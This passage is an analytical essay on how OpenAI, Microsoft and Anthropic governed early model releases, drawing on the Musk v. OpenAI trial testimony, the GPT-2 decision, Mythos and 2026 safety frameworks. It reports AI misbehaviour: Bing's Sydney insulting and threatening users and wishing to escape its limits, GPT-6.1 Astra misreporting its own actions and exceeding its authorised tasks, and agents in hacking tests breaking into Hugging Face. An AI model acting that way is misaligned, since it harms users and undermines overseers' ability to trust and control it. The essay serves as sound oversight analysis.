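Kokotajlo, Campbell and Hagey's sources may all have been repeating what people at OpenAI told one another at the time, so the four confirmations should not be treated as independent. Microsoft's reversal is stronger evidence because it was against the company's interest. The test very probably happened without prior approval.

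Campbell's assessment of the test also seems right. Nobody has linked it to any serious harm, but Microsoft had helped write the rule and apparently broke it the first time an important product was at stake.

Hagey's reporting includes a second incident from the same winter. Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. If the report is accurate, the directors could not rely on the chief executive to tell them whether a safety review had taken place.

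### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said on a podcast in May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. She repeated this under oath for the trial, adding that she had seen screenshots on Twitter. She testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and that she concluded Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him.

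Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale happening without anyone telling the directors, and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. By "the entire board" she must have meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were also on the board and knew about the launch.

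Altman said in 2024 that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. The launch also may well not have seemed important enough to take to the directors. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a research preview, and developers had been able to use closely related models through the API for months. Journalists later reported that some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week and that the highest guess was 100,000, but it passed a million users in five days.

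This explains why OpenAI was unprepared for ChatGPT's popularity, but it is a weaker excuse for not telling the directors. According to Business Standard, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft, its main investor, a few weeks' notice. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. OpenAI therefore had time to email its directors as well.

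The episode is evidence of poor oversight more than of careless testing. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests and ran a filter over its conversations, and the directors might well have approved the launch if anyone had asked them. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Toner made a more serious charge on the same podcast, saying Altman had multiple times given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes were working. Tasha McCauley, who voted with Toner to fire Altman, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to Piedmont Exedra.

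OpenAI's reply to Toner, quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, cited a review of the firing that a law firm had carried out for the new board. The review concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This does not fully rebut Toner, who also denied that an alarming technical advance had prompted the firing. She said the problem was Altman's dishonesty, and a chief executive can mislead directors about safety reviews even when the products are safe.

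### GPT-4's months of testing

OpenAI was much more careful with GPT-4 than with ChatGPT. The main evidence is the system card it published with GPT-4, which describes the model's risks, the tests OpenAI ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023.

During that time OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to do red-teaming, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. Many of them used an early version with few safeguards. The system card shows some of that version's answers to dangerous questions beside the released version's refusals.

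The testers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a person editing its work, although its tendency to make things up limited its value. It was useful for drafting phishing emails but poor at turning newly found software flaws into working attacks. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 after further training was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content.

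OpenAI also asked forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might affect competition between laboratories. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the danger of a race. To its credit, OpenAI published this advice, but it launched GPT-4 with a livestreamed demonstration.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who joined the red team in 2022, gave a less flattering account in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* He wrote that the project "wasn't up to par", with only about 30 participants, half of them not really engaged. The system card gives a larger number, but OpenAI may have recruited more people after he stopped. His account also shows that the number of testers is a poor measure of the quality of the testing.

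Labenz was worried enough to approach one of OpenAI's directors. By his account, the director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was powerful, but had never used it. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the project for talking about it. His story matches what Toner and McCauley later said about how little the outside directors knew, although he published it only after the firing, when the directors' side of the story was in the news.

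Even with these faults, GPT-4's testing is among the best evidence that OpenAI was cautious. The company had a better model than the one behind ChatGPT and kept it out of its own product for more than three months, while ChatGPT was attracting enormous attention. It also published detailed findings that could embarrass it, including examples of what the model would do without safeguards. But one large gap in the months of testing was that Microsoft had already put GPT-4 into Bing on 7 February, five weeks before OpenAI published the system card.

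### Bing's hostile chatbot

The new Bing was at first available only to a limited group of users. One of them was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, who had a long conversation with it in mid-February. The chatbot told him that its real name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape the limits of a search engine. It also said that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Other users reported insults and threats from the chatbot.

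The episode tested whether the reviews before release could find serious problems, although it was not misuse, since Roose was not trying to harm anyone. The reviews had evidently either missed this problem or not led to a fix. Microsoft said in an October 2023 statement that its staff and OpenAI's had tested the underlying model extensively, and that a team of experts then ran numerous rounds of red-teaming on Bing itself. Other testers used it as ordinary customers would. Microsoft responded to the bad publicity by limiting the number of exchanges in each conversation, because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones.

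Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the conversation was part of the learning process and that such things would be impossible to discover in the laboratory. Microsoft had defended Tay in nearly the same way in 2016. The argument is even weaker here because a user had already discovered the problem. Fortune (2023) found that in November 2022 a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, which had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed".

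That complaint does not prove that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been trying out chat features there since late 2020 with earlier models, so an older system may have written the insults. Which model it was matters little in judging Microsoft's care, because the company had a public warning, more than two months before the launch, that a chatbot with the same name was abusing its users.

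Business Standard's summary of the Wall Street Journal report also says that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about rushing its technology into Bing. The warning may be genuine, but the evidence for it is a press report about a tense partnership, and OpenAI's staff had an obvious reason to tell reporters about it after the launch went badly. If a joint body like the Deployment Safety Board approved the release, OpenAI could also have objected formally.

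### Murati and the lawyers' advice

The most widely reported safety testimony at the trial came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she had the safety board review the model anyway. Peters (2026) reports these details in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

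*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) relied on Peters's report but left out that last step, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had skipped its review. According to Piedmont Exedra's court report, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none.

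Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is a reasonable opinion about governance, but not evidence that the conduct took place. If Molo and Murati were talking about the same model, which seems likely, Murati's sworn account contradicts Molo's claim that nobody reviewed it.

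This dispute and the test in India were about a year apart and differ on the most important point, but some accounts have also confused them because both involve GPT-4 and the same safety board.

| | Test in India | Disputed legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2022 | 2023, if the model was GPT-4 Turbo |
| Who acted | Microsoft | Altman |
| Complaint | Microsoft used GPT-4 without approval | Altman misreported what OpenAI's lawyers had decided |
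| Did the safety board review the model first? | Very probably not | Yes, according to Murati |
| Main evidence | Campbell's testimony, journalism, Microsoft's reported reversal | Murati's testimony |

Murati's evidence is strong on what Altman told her and what she did next, but weaker on whether he lied. She knew that Kwon's version was different, but she could only infer what Kwon or his staff had told Altman, and Altman could have misunderstood them. An innocent mistake is harder to believe because others complained of similar behaviour. Sutskever wrote in a 52-page memo to the directors that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and part of the memo was read out in one of the depositions. The memo dates from the time of the events, but Sutskever wrote it to persuade the directors.

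The safety process worked this time, but only because a senior executive distrusted her chief executive enough to check what he had told her, which a less confident manager might not have done.

### What the verdict decided

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk got none of the $150 billion he had asked for.

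The jury's finding was about the date of the lawsuit, so jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, or whether Microsoft had broken the rules in India. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against OpenAI's conduct on safety. The judge had also kept the wider argument about AI risk out of the trial. When Molo said, with the jury out of the room, that "we could all die" because of AI, the judge told the lawyers that she would not permit such statements in front of the jury. In *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, Delouya, Gold and Maruf quote her as saying that plenty of people would not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either.

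OpenAI's defence was largely about Musk. Its lawyers argued that he had supported a for-profit arm, had failed to get control of the company, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This defence has no bearing on whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved a particular model, though it may well be a good answer to the lawsuit.

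### How far to trust the witnesses

Almost everyone who testified had some stake in the outcome or in how people would remember these events.

| Person | Kind of evidence | Reason for doubt | Reason for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Sworn testimony | Runs a competing AI company | Wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 |
| Helen Toner | Podcast, then sworn testimony | Has to defend her vote to fire Altman | Gave the same account of ChatGPT two years apart |
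| Tasha McCauley | Sworn testimony | Cast the same vote | Described the same problems as Toner |
| Shivon Zilis | Sworn testimony | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him | Toner also said that nobody had told her about ChatGPT |
| Rosie Campbell | Sworn testimony | Left after OpenAI closed her team | Made concessions that helped OpenAI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Newspaper interview | Heard about India from others | Risked shares worth about $1.7 million to speak freely |
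| Sam Altman | Sworn testimony and interviews | Was a defendant and the subject of the complaints | Faced hostile questioning under oath |

Murati's evidence is the most persuasive because not all of it counts against Altman. Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives* puts the value of her company, Thinking Machines Lab, at $12 billion, so she could gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. But if she had only wanted to damage Altman, she would probably have defended the directors who fired him. Instead, she criticised the way they had done it and said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

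Campbell's testimony was similarly balanced. Besides saying that the model in India was not very dangerous, she agreed under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this speculative. Much of her testimony was about 2024, when OpenAI broke up its long-term safety teams, so it provides little evidence about the earlier releases.

Memory is also a problem, because the trial took place about two and a half years after Altman's firing and more than three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Zilis said one exchange of messages was "not in my neurons". At the trial she also remembered some messages that she had not recalled in her deposition, explaining that she had since reviewed the documents many times. One of OpenAI's lawyers remarked sarcastically on her recovered memories. Witnesses who refresh their memory from documents that lawyers have chosen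 may sincerely remember the lawyers' version of events.

The jury also saw only the segments of the recorded depositions that lawyers on both sides chose, and reporters then quoted only a few sentences from those. Some reports contain plain mistakes. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) makes clear that she was talking about Altman.

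What the trial evidence left out matters even more. The trial was about a charity's mission and Altman's honesty, so Musk's lawyers looked for occasions when a safety review had gone wrong. Neither side had much reason to show the jury the reviews that went smoothly or the records of staff who removed spammers from GPT-3. The public therefore knows of a handful of alleged lapses but not how many decisions the Deployment Safety Board made. Three lapses would be alarming if there had been only five reviews, but would look like the ordinary failings of a new procedure if there had been a hundred.

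Until May 2024, however, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of what he owned. Others presumably signed and kept quiet, so some lapses from the early years may never have become public.

No other early laboratory has gone through a comparable trial over its release decisions. OpenAI had outside directors who fired its chief executive, a co-founder rich enough to sue it for years, and former staff willing to give up money to talk. Google's reasons for holding back LaMDA are known mostly from journalism, and DeepMind's reasons for its year of silence about Gopher are hardly known. A count of known lapses will therefore be highest for OpenAI, whether or not it was the least careful.

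## How participants and critics have retold the GPT-2 decision

Like the witnesses in Musk's lawsuit, the people who have retold the story of GPT-2 since 2019 have had reasons to remember events in a particular way. Their accounts are easier to check than the witnesses' because OpenAI publicly explained its decision at the time. Where a later account differs from that explanation, the difference may reflect the teller's perspective more than the facts about GPT-2.

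### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 that it was withholding the trained GPT-2 model because of concerns about malicious applications. Many people remember it declaring the model "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI called its approach an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also thought that concerns about misuse could grow over time.

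The phrase appeared in the press by the next day. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, began his article in The Independent by saying that the software's creators thought it too dangerous to make public. The OpenAI statements he then quoted were all milder. A host of Changelog's podcast *Practical AI* mentioned a similar article in Wired. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called one such headline "overwrought" (Mitchell).

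The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* explains how so many similar stories appeared at once. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists, who agreed to publish nothing before a set time on 14 February. Roughly half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and The Next Web thought that combining the two caused much of the confusion. OpenAI's representatives later said they weren't completely sure that GPT-2 was safe, but had not meant journalists to believe it was known to be dangerous. They said they were more worried about text generators in general.

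The headlines left out OpenAI's doubt, which careful readers noticed at the time. Howard pointed out the day after the announcement that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident. The headline writers had some excuse, since withholding a model for fear of misuse is easily understood as calling it dangerous, and the term "responsible disclosure" also suggested that OpenAI had found a definite danger.

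This omission affects how people judge the decision now. If OpenAI had declared GPT-2 dangerous, the uneventful full release would suggest that it was wrong, but if OpenAI was only unsure, it had already allowed for that outcome. Attributing the weaker claim to OpenAI is fairer, but that claim was almost impossible to disprove because OpenAI never specified what evidence would settle the question.

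By 2026 many accounts attributed the phrase to OpenAI itself. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts it in quotation marks as OpenAI's declaration. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* opens with the same claim and adds that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. LiFO's Greek article *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;*, published in April 2026, has an almost identical opening. Neither opening quotes Amodei.

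Amodei wrote the 2019 announcement with six other people, including Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. It argued that withholding GPT-2 would give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. The remark attributed to Amodei roughly summarizes that argument, but it was the group's argument and not his alone. By 2026 he was running Anthropic and warning about another model, so it was simpler to tell a story about one man raising the alarm twice than about a group.

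### What Jack Clark thought five years later

Clark ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, a June 2024 issue of his newsletter, he reviewed what he and his colleagues had got right and wrong.

He thought the team had foreseen the right misuses but badly misjudged the timing. People did use language models for misleading articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, but mostly years later and with much better models. He wrote that the dangers that had seemed "imminent and significant" to the team had so far also mattered less than it expected. He thought the most disruptive use had probably been low-grade text generated to make money online, which was not on OpenAI's list of malicious uses.

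Clark blamed this partly on the team's habit of asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model. Few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money, and he thought misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use. That can be only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could, from 2019, type a sentence and have one of the released versions of GPT-2 continue it. OpenAI still found very little misuse that year. The poor quality of GPT-2's writing probably deterred people at least as much as the difficulty of running it.

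He also thought the team had done too few experiments. For example, OpenAI had warned that people could use GPT-2 to impersonate others online but had not tested whether they could. Clark considered the study comparing GPT-2's news stories with real ones a helpful exception, though its results came only after the first decision to withhold the model.

Clark remembers the team making "some very confident claims", but the announcement he helped write is full of doubt. His word "imminent" is also more confident than the announcement, which did not predict when any misuse would happen. He may have absorbed the popular version over five years. He may also be remembering how people at OpenAI felt in private, in which case the headlines reflected the mood inside the company better than the announcement did.

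He claims that withholding GPT-2 made copies of it spread faster. He suspects that fewer groups would have built similar models if OpenAI had published its own, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. What Connor Leahy and the Grover team said about their reasons for building models gives this some support. But the number of copies is a poor measure of safety. If OpenAI had published the full model in February 2019, a spammer could have downloaded the original immediately instead of needing a copy. Withholding it may have encouraged people to build copies, but the first good full-size one still took six months to appear.

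Clark argues more convincingly that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so quickly. Using deliberately high figures, he estimated that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell from $100,000 in 2019 to $500 in 2024. At that rate, the cost halved about every eight months, slightly less time than OpenAI took to release the full model.

Clark used these lessons to argue against several proposals that were popular in 2024, including licences for developing AI and rules that would make large open models harder to release. He warned that governments rarely give back powers they have gained. He still supported one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

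As a co-founder of an AI company, Clark had an interest in lighter regulation, and one mistimed forecast about a weak model is little evidence for a general view of regulation. But he also had reasons not to write the essay, which embarrassed him and did not help Anthropic's reputation for foresight. His admissions about 2019 therefore deserve more trust than the policy lessons he drew from them.

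### OpenAI and Miles Brundage

OpenAI gave a different explanation in March 2025, on a web page titled *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single "discontinuous moment", when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A laboratory that expects this can only practise for the moment by treating its current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which is how OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2. It had since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems, and its main argument for iterative deployment is that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

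Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left OpenAI, accused the company on X of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He wrote that none of the decision had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

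OpenAI was partly right. There is good evidence that it was more cautious than GPT-2 alone required, because it wanted practice for AGI. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. He said OpenAI was creating its own because none existed in AI. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee in Shevlane's interviews, similarly recalled thinking that researchers had to start changing how they published "when it will seem like a big joke", or they would not be ready in five years, when it was very important.

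It is much harder to find evidence that OpenAI wanted this practice because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. OpenAI did not mention a sudden arrival in its 2019 announcement. It predicted that language models would keep improving with more data and computing power, and that concerns about publication might grow over time. Cameron also spoke of rapid progress over several years. In his 2024 essay, Clark recalled looking at GPT-2 and seeing "all the successors to it" that OpenAI could build by making it bigger. All three described fast but continuous improvement.

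The best evidence for OpenAI's version is Sutskever's email of January 2016 about a hard takeoff, the most extreme kind of sudden arrival of AGI. He co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement three years later, and some people at OpenAI probably did still expect a jump in 2019. But nobody has produced a document connecting that belief to GPT-2, and practising on weaker models is just as sensible if progress is gradual. On the 2025 page, OpenAI also says that it withheld GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications", which is a sufficient reason without any theory of how AGI will arrive.

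Brundage's claim that the release foreshadowed iterative deployment is mostly right too. When OpenAI introduced staged release in May 2019, it said it wanted to give people time to study the models, discuss their implications and judge the effects after each stage. That November, OpenAI said it had completed the process to provide a test case for developers of "future powerful models". Staging also made each increase in model size smaller. The full GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, but each version OpenAI released was only two or three times the size of the one before.

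However, "100% consistent" is an exaggeration. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced no further stages, and MIT Technology Review described staged release as a revision of OpenAI's original position. Staged release also differs from iterative deployment, in which OpenAI learns from one system how to build the next and usually keeps the weights private. With GPT-2, it published versions of a model it had already finished, and could not take any of them back.

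OpenAI could stop the next stage of the release, but it could not turn off a model that people had already downloaded. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, misses this difference. Mowshowitz defended the 2019 decision on the ground that OpenAI tested its fears while it could still turn the model off, and wrote that the fears look silly only in hindsight.

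Mowshowitz also quoted a slightly different version of OpenAI's page, in which OpenAI wrote of "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and "when we didn't release the model". The page now reads "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release". OpenAI seems to have edited the passage, which is now a little less critical of its former staff and acknowledges that OpenAI did eventually release GPT-2.

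Brundage cared about this history because of how OpenAI might use it. He wrote on X that the page seemed to set up a burden of proof in which people who raised concerns would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". The single-author essay in MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* is harsher. According to the essay, OpenAI often made decisions that were wrong by the standards of its own earlier statements, so it needed to have changed its mind about something.

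That explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because companies also change their minds sincerely. The 2025 version clearly suited OpenAI, though. It presented the company's best-known act of caution as a mistake it had outgrown, at a time when former employees were accusing it of neglecting safety. Brundage also had a stake, since he was defending his own work, but his account agrees better with what OpenAI wrote in 2019.

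OpenAI's tone has changed again. In a 2026 essay on its website, the company predicted further jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed and said that it would withhold further scaling if necessary. The essay does not strictly contradict OpenAI's 2025 statement, because a series of large jumps differs from the single moment described there. Still, it would have been odd for OpenAI to publish the essay alongside a story about having learned to be less cautious.

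### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not yet offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave a group of companies and other organisations access under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. The announcement immediately reminded journalists of GPT-2.

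Anthropic offered much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in February 2019. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting it. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

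| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse the company feared | Fake news, abuse, spam and phishing | Attacks on software |
| Evidence it offered | Sample texts and scores on language tests | Specific flaws, working attacks and a comparison with an earlier model |
| Early access | A demo for some journalists; research partners from May | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
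| Purpose of the delay | Public discussion | Repairing flaws before attackers found them |
| Plan for wider release | None, beyond a promise to discuss the strategy in six months | Develop safeguards on a less dangerous model first |

Romero (2026) argued in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that OpenAI was cautious about GPT-2 out of ignorance, while Anthropic withheld Mythos because it knew exactly what the model could do. That is broadly right, although outsiders initially had to rely heavily on Anthropic's word. LiFO pointed out that Anthropic had built and tested the model itself, and stood to gain if people thought its system was the cleverest yet. The company also planned to charge its partners five times as much for Mythos as for its previous model after they used up $100 million in free credits.

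However, a software flaw is much easier to check than a prediction about propaganda. OpenBSD's programmers can look at the faulty code and see whether the attack works. Outsiders could not check the total of "thousands" this way, because publishing a flaw before anyone has repaired it would help attackers. A remark by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, also gave Anthropic some indirect support. He said that AI-written security reports had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". He was talking about AI tools in general, so his remark supports Anthropic's account of the trend more than its claims about this model.

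The delay was also more useful for Mythos than for GPT-2. Mythos's developer could warn software makers and wait for repairs, and attackers would be unable to exploit any flaw that a partner repaired during the delay, even after they got a similar model. With GPT-2, as EFF had complained in 2019, there were no software makers to warn and no repairs to wait for, so OpenAI could only hope that people would become more sceptical of what they read.

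Writers retold the GPT-2 story as a false alarm, a precedent, or both. LiFO noted that far more powerful models had followed GPT-2 without bringing Armageddon, though it concluded that this time Amodei might be right. The Decoder recalled the industry's dismissive reaction in 2019 and contrasted it with the "real evidence" for Mythos. But it also presented GPT-2 as a precedent, quoting Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who said in 2019 that the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set an example for later projects. If GPT-2 is seen as a precedent, Cameron's prediction that new publication habits would be very important within about five years looks fairly good.

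Neither use of the story proves much. The OpenBSD flaw found in 2026 does not make the news stories GPT-2 wrote in 2019 any more dangerous, and the weakness of those stories is no reason to doubt that the flaw is real. The main connection between the two cases is that Amodei and Clark both worked on GPT-2 and then helped found Anthropic. Clark thinks they recognised the right kinds of misuse but expected them too soon. That mistake in timing would be a good reason to distrust another forecast from them, but Anthropic was reporting things that Mythos had already done.

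Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported in October that Amodei defended Anthropic's record by citing the four months it had held Mythos back. That was less than half as long as OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, risked disappointing paying customers.

The following month, Raw Story applied the old phrase "too dangerous to release" to new AI models in the full headline of *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). The article relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest models could be released safely.

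## Judging early releases by the rules of their time and by later rules

People who retell the GPT-2 story usually judge OpenAI by what happened afterwards. The rules that laboratories and governments have adopted since 2023 allow a more exact comparison, because they list what a developer must do before releasing a model. But the comparison can mislead, since some of these duties concern dangers that no model posed in 2019 or depend on institutions that did not yet exist.

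### What a frontier laboratory has to do in 2026

The later rules come from companies' own frontier safety frameworks, a European Union code of practice and a California law. The EU published its voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. California's governor signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers built on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so the three sets of rules overlap a good deal. They contain six main expectations.

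A laboratory should decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if, for example, it gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development.

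The laboratory should test each new model against its thresholds before release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires this before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, but Google can exempt releases to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined user may get around the released model's refusals.

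Standards for outside evaluation are less settled. The EU code requires independent evaluators, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. OpenAI promises to use them only if it thinks a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) guarantees a full outside review in two cases: when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the company's risk report leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one.

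Someone identifiable should make the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, senior leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders cannot tell from it whom to hold responsible.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. Companies that follow the EU code send a more detailed report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

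Finally, they must report serious incidents. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts California's deadline at 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The EU allows two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These rules are not equally binding. California can fine a company for breaking SB 53, but a company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, but any company in a race could make the same argument. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier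 Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses what twelve of these frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model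 "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI tested the finished model against a standard, found that it fell short, dropped a planned product and told the public why. With GPT-2, it had decided first and gathered most of its evidence later. But Jain described the standard in words rather than as a score, so outsiders still had to trust OpenAI's judgement of how far the model fell short. The problem was also the model's own behaviour, whereas the early laboratories worried mainly about how people would use their models.

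An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is a better example of how OpenAI now deals with misuse. In August 2026, OpenAI found evidence that this model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and delayed it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI had another reason to slow down, because in July AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened the security around them.

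On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI planned to give its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The 2025 text requires it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold. Outsiders can at least compare what OpenAI did with what it had written, which nobody could do in 2019.

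OpenAI later acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the requirements include safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Four releases and six expectations

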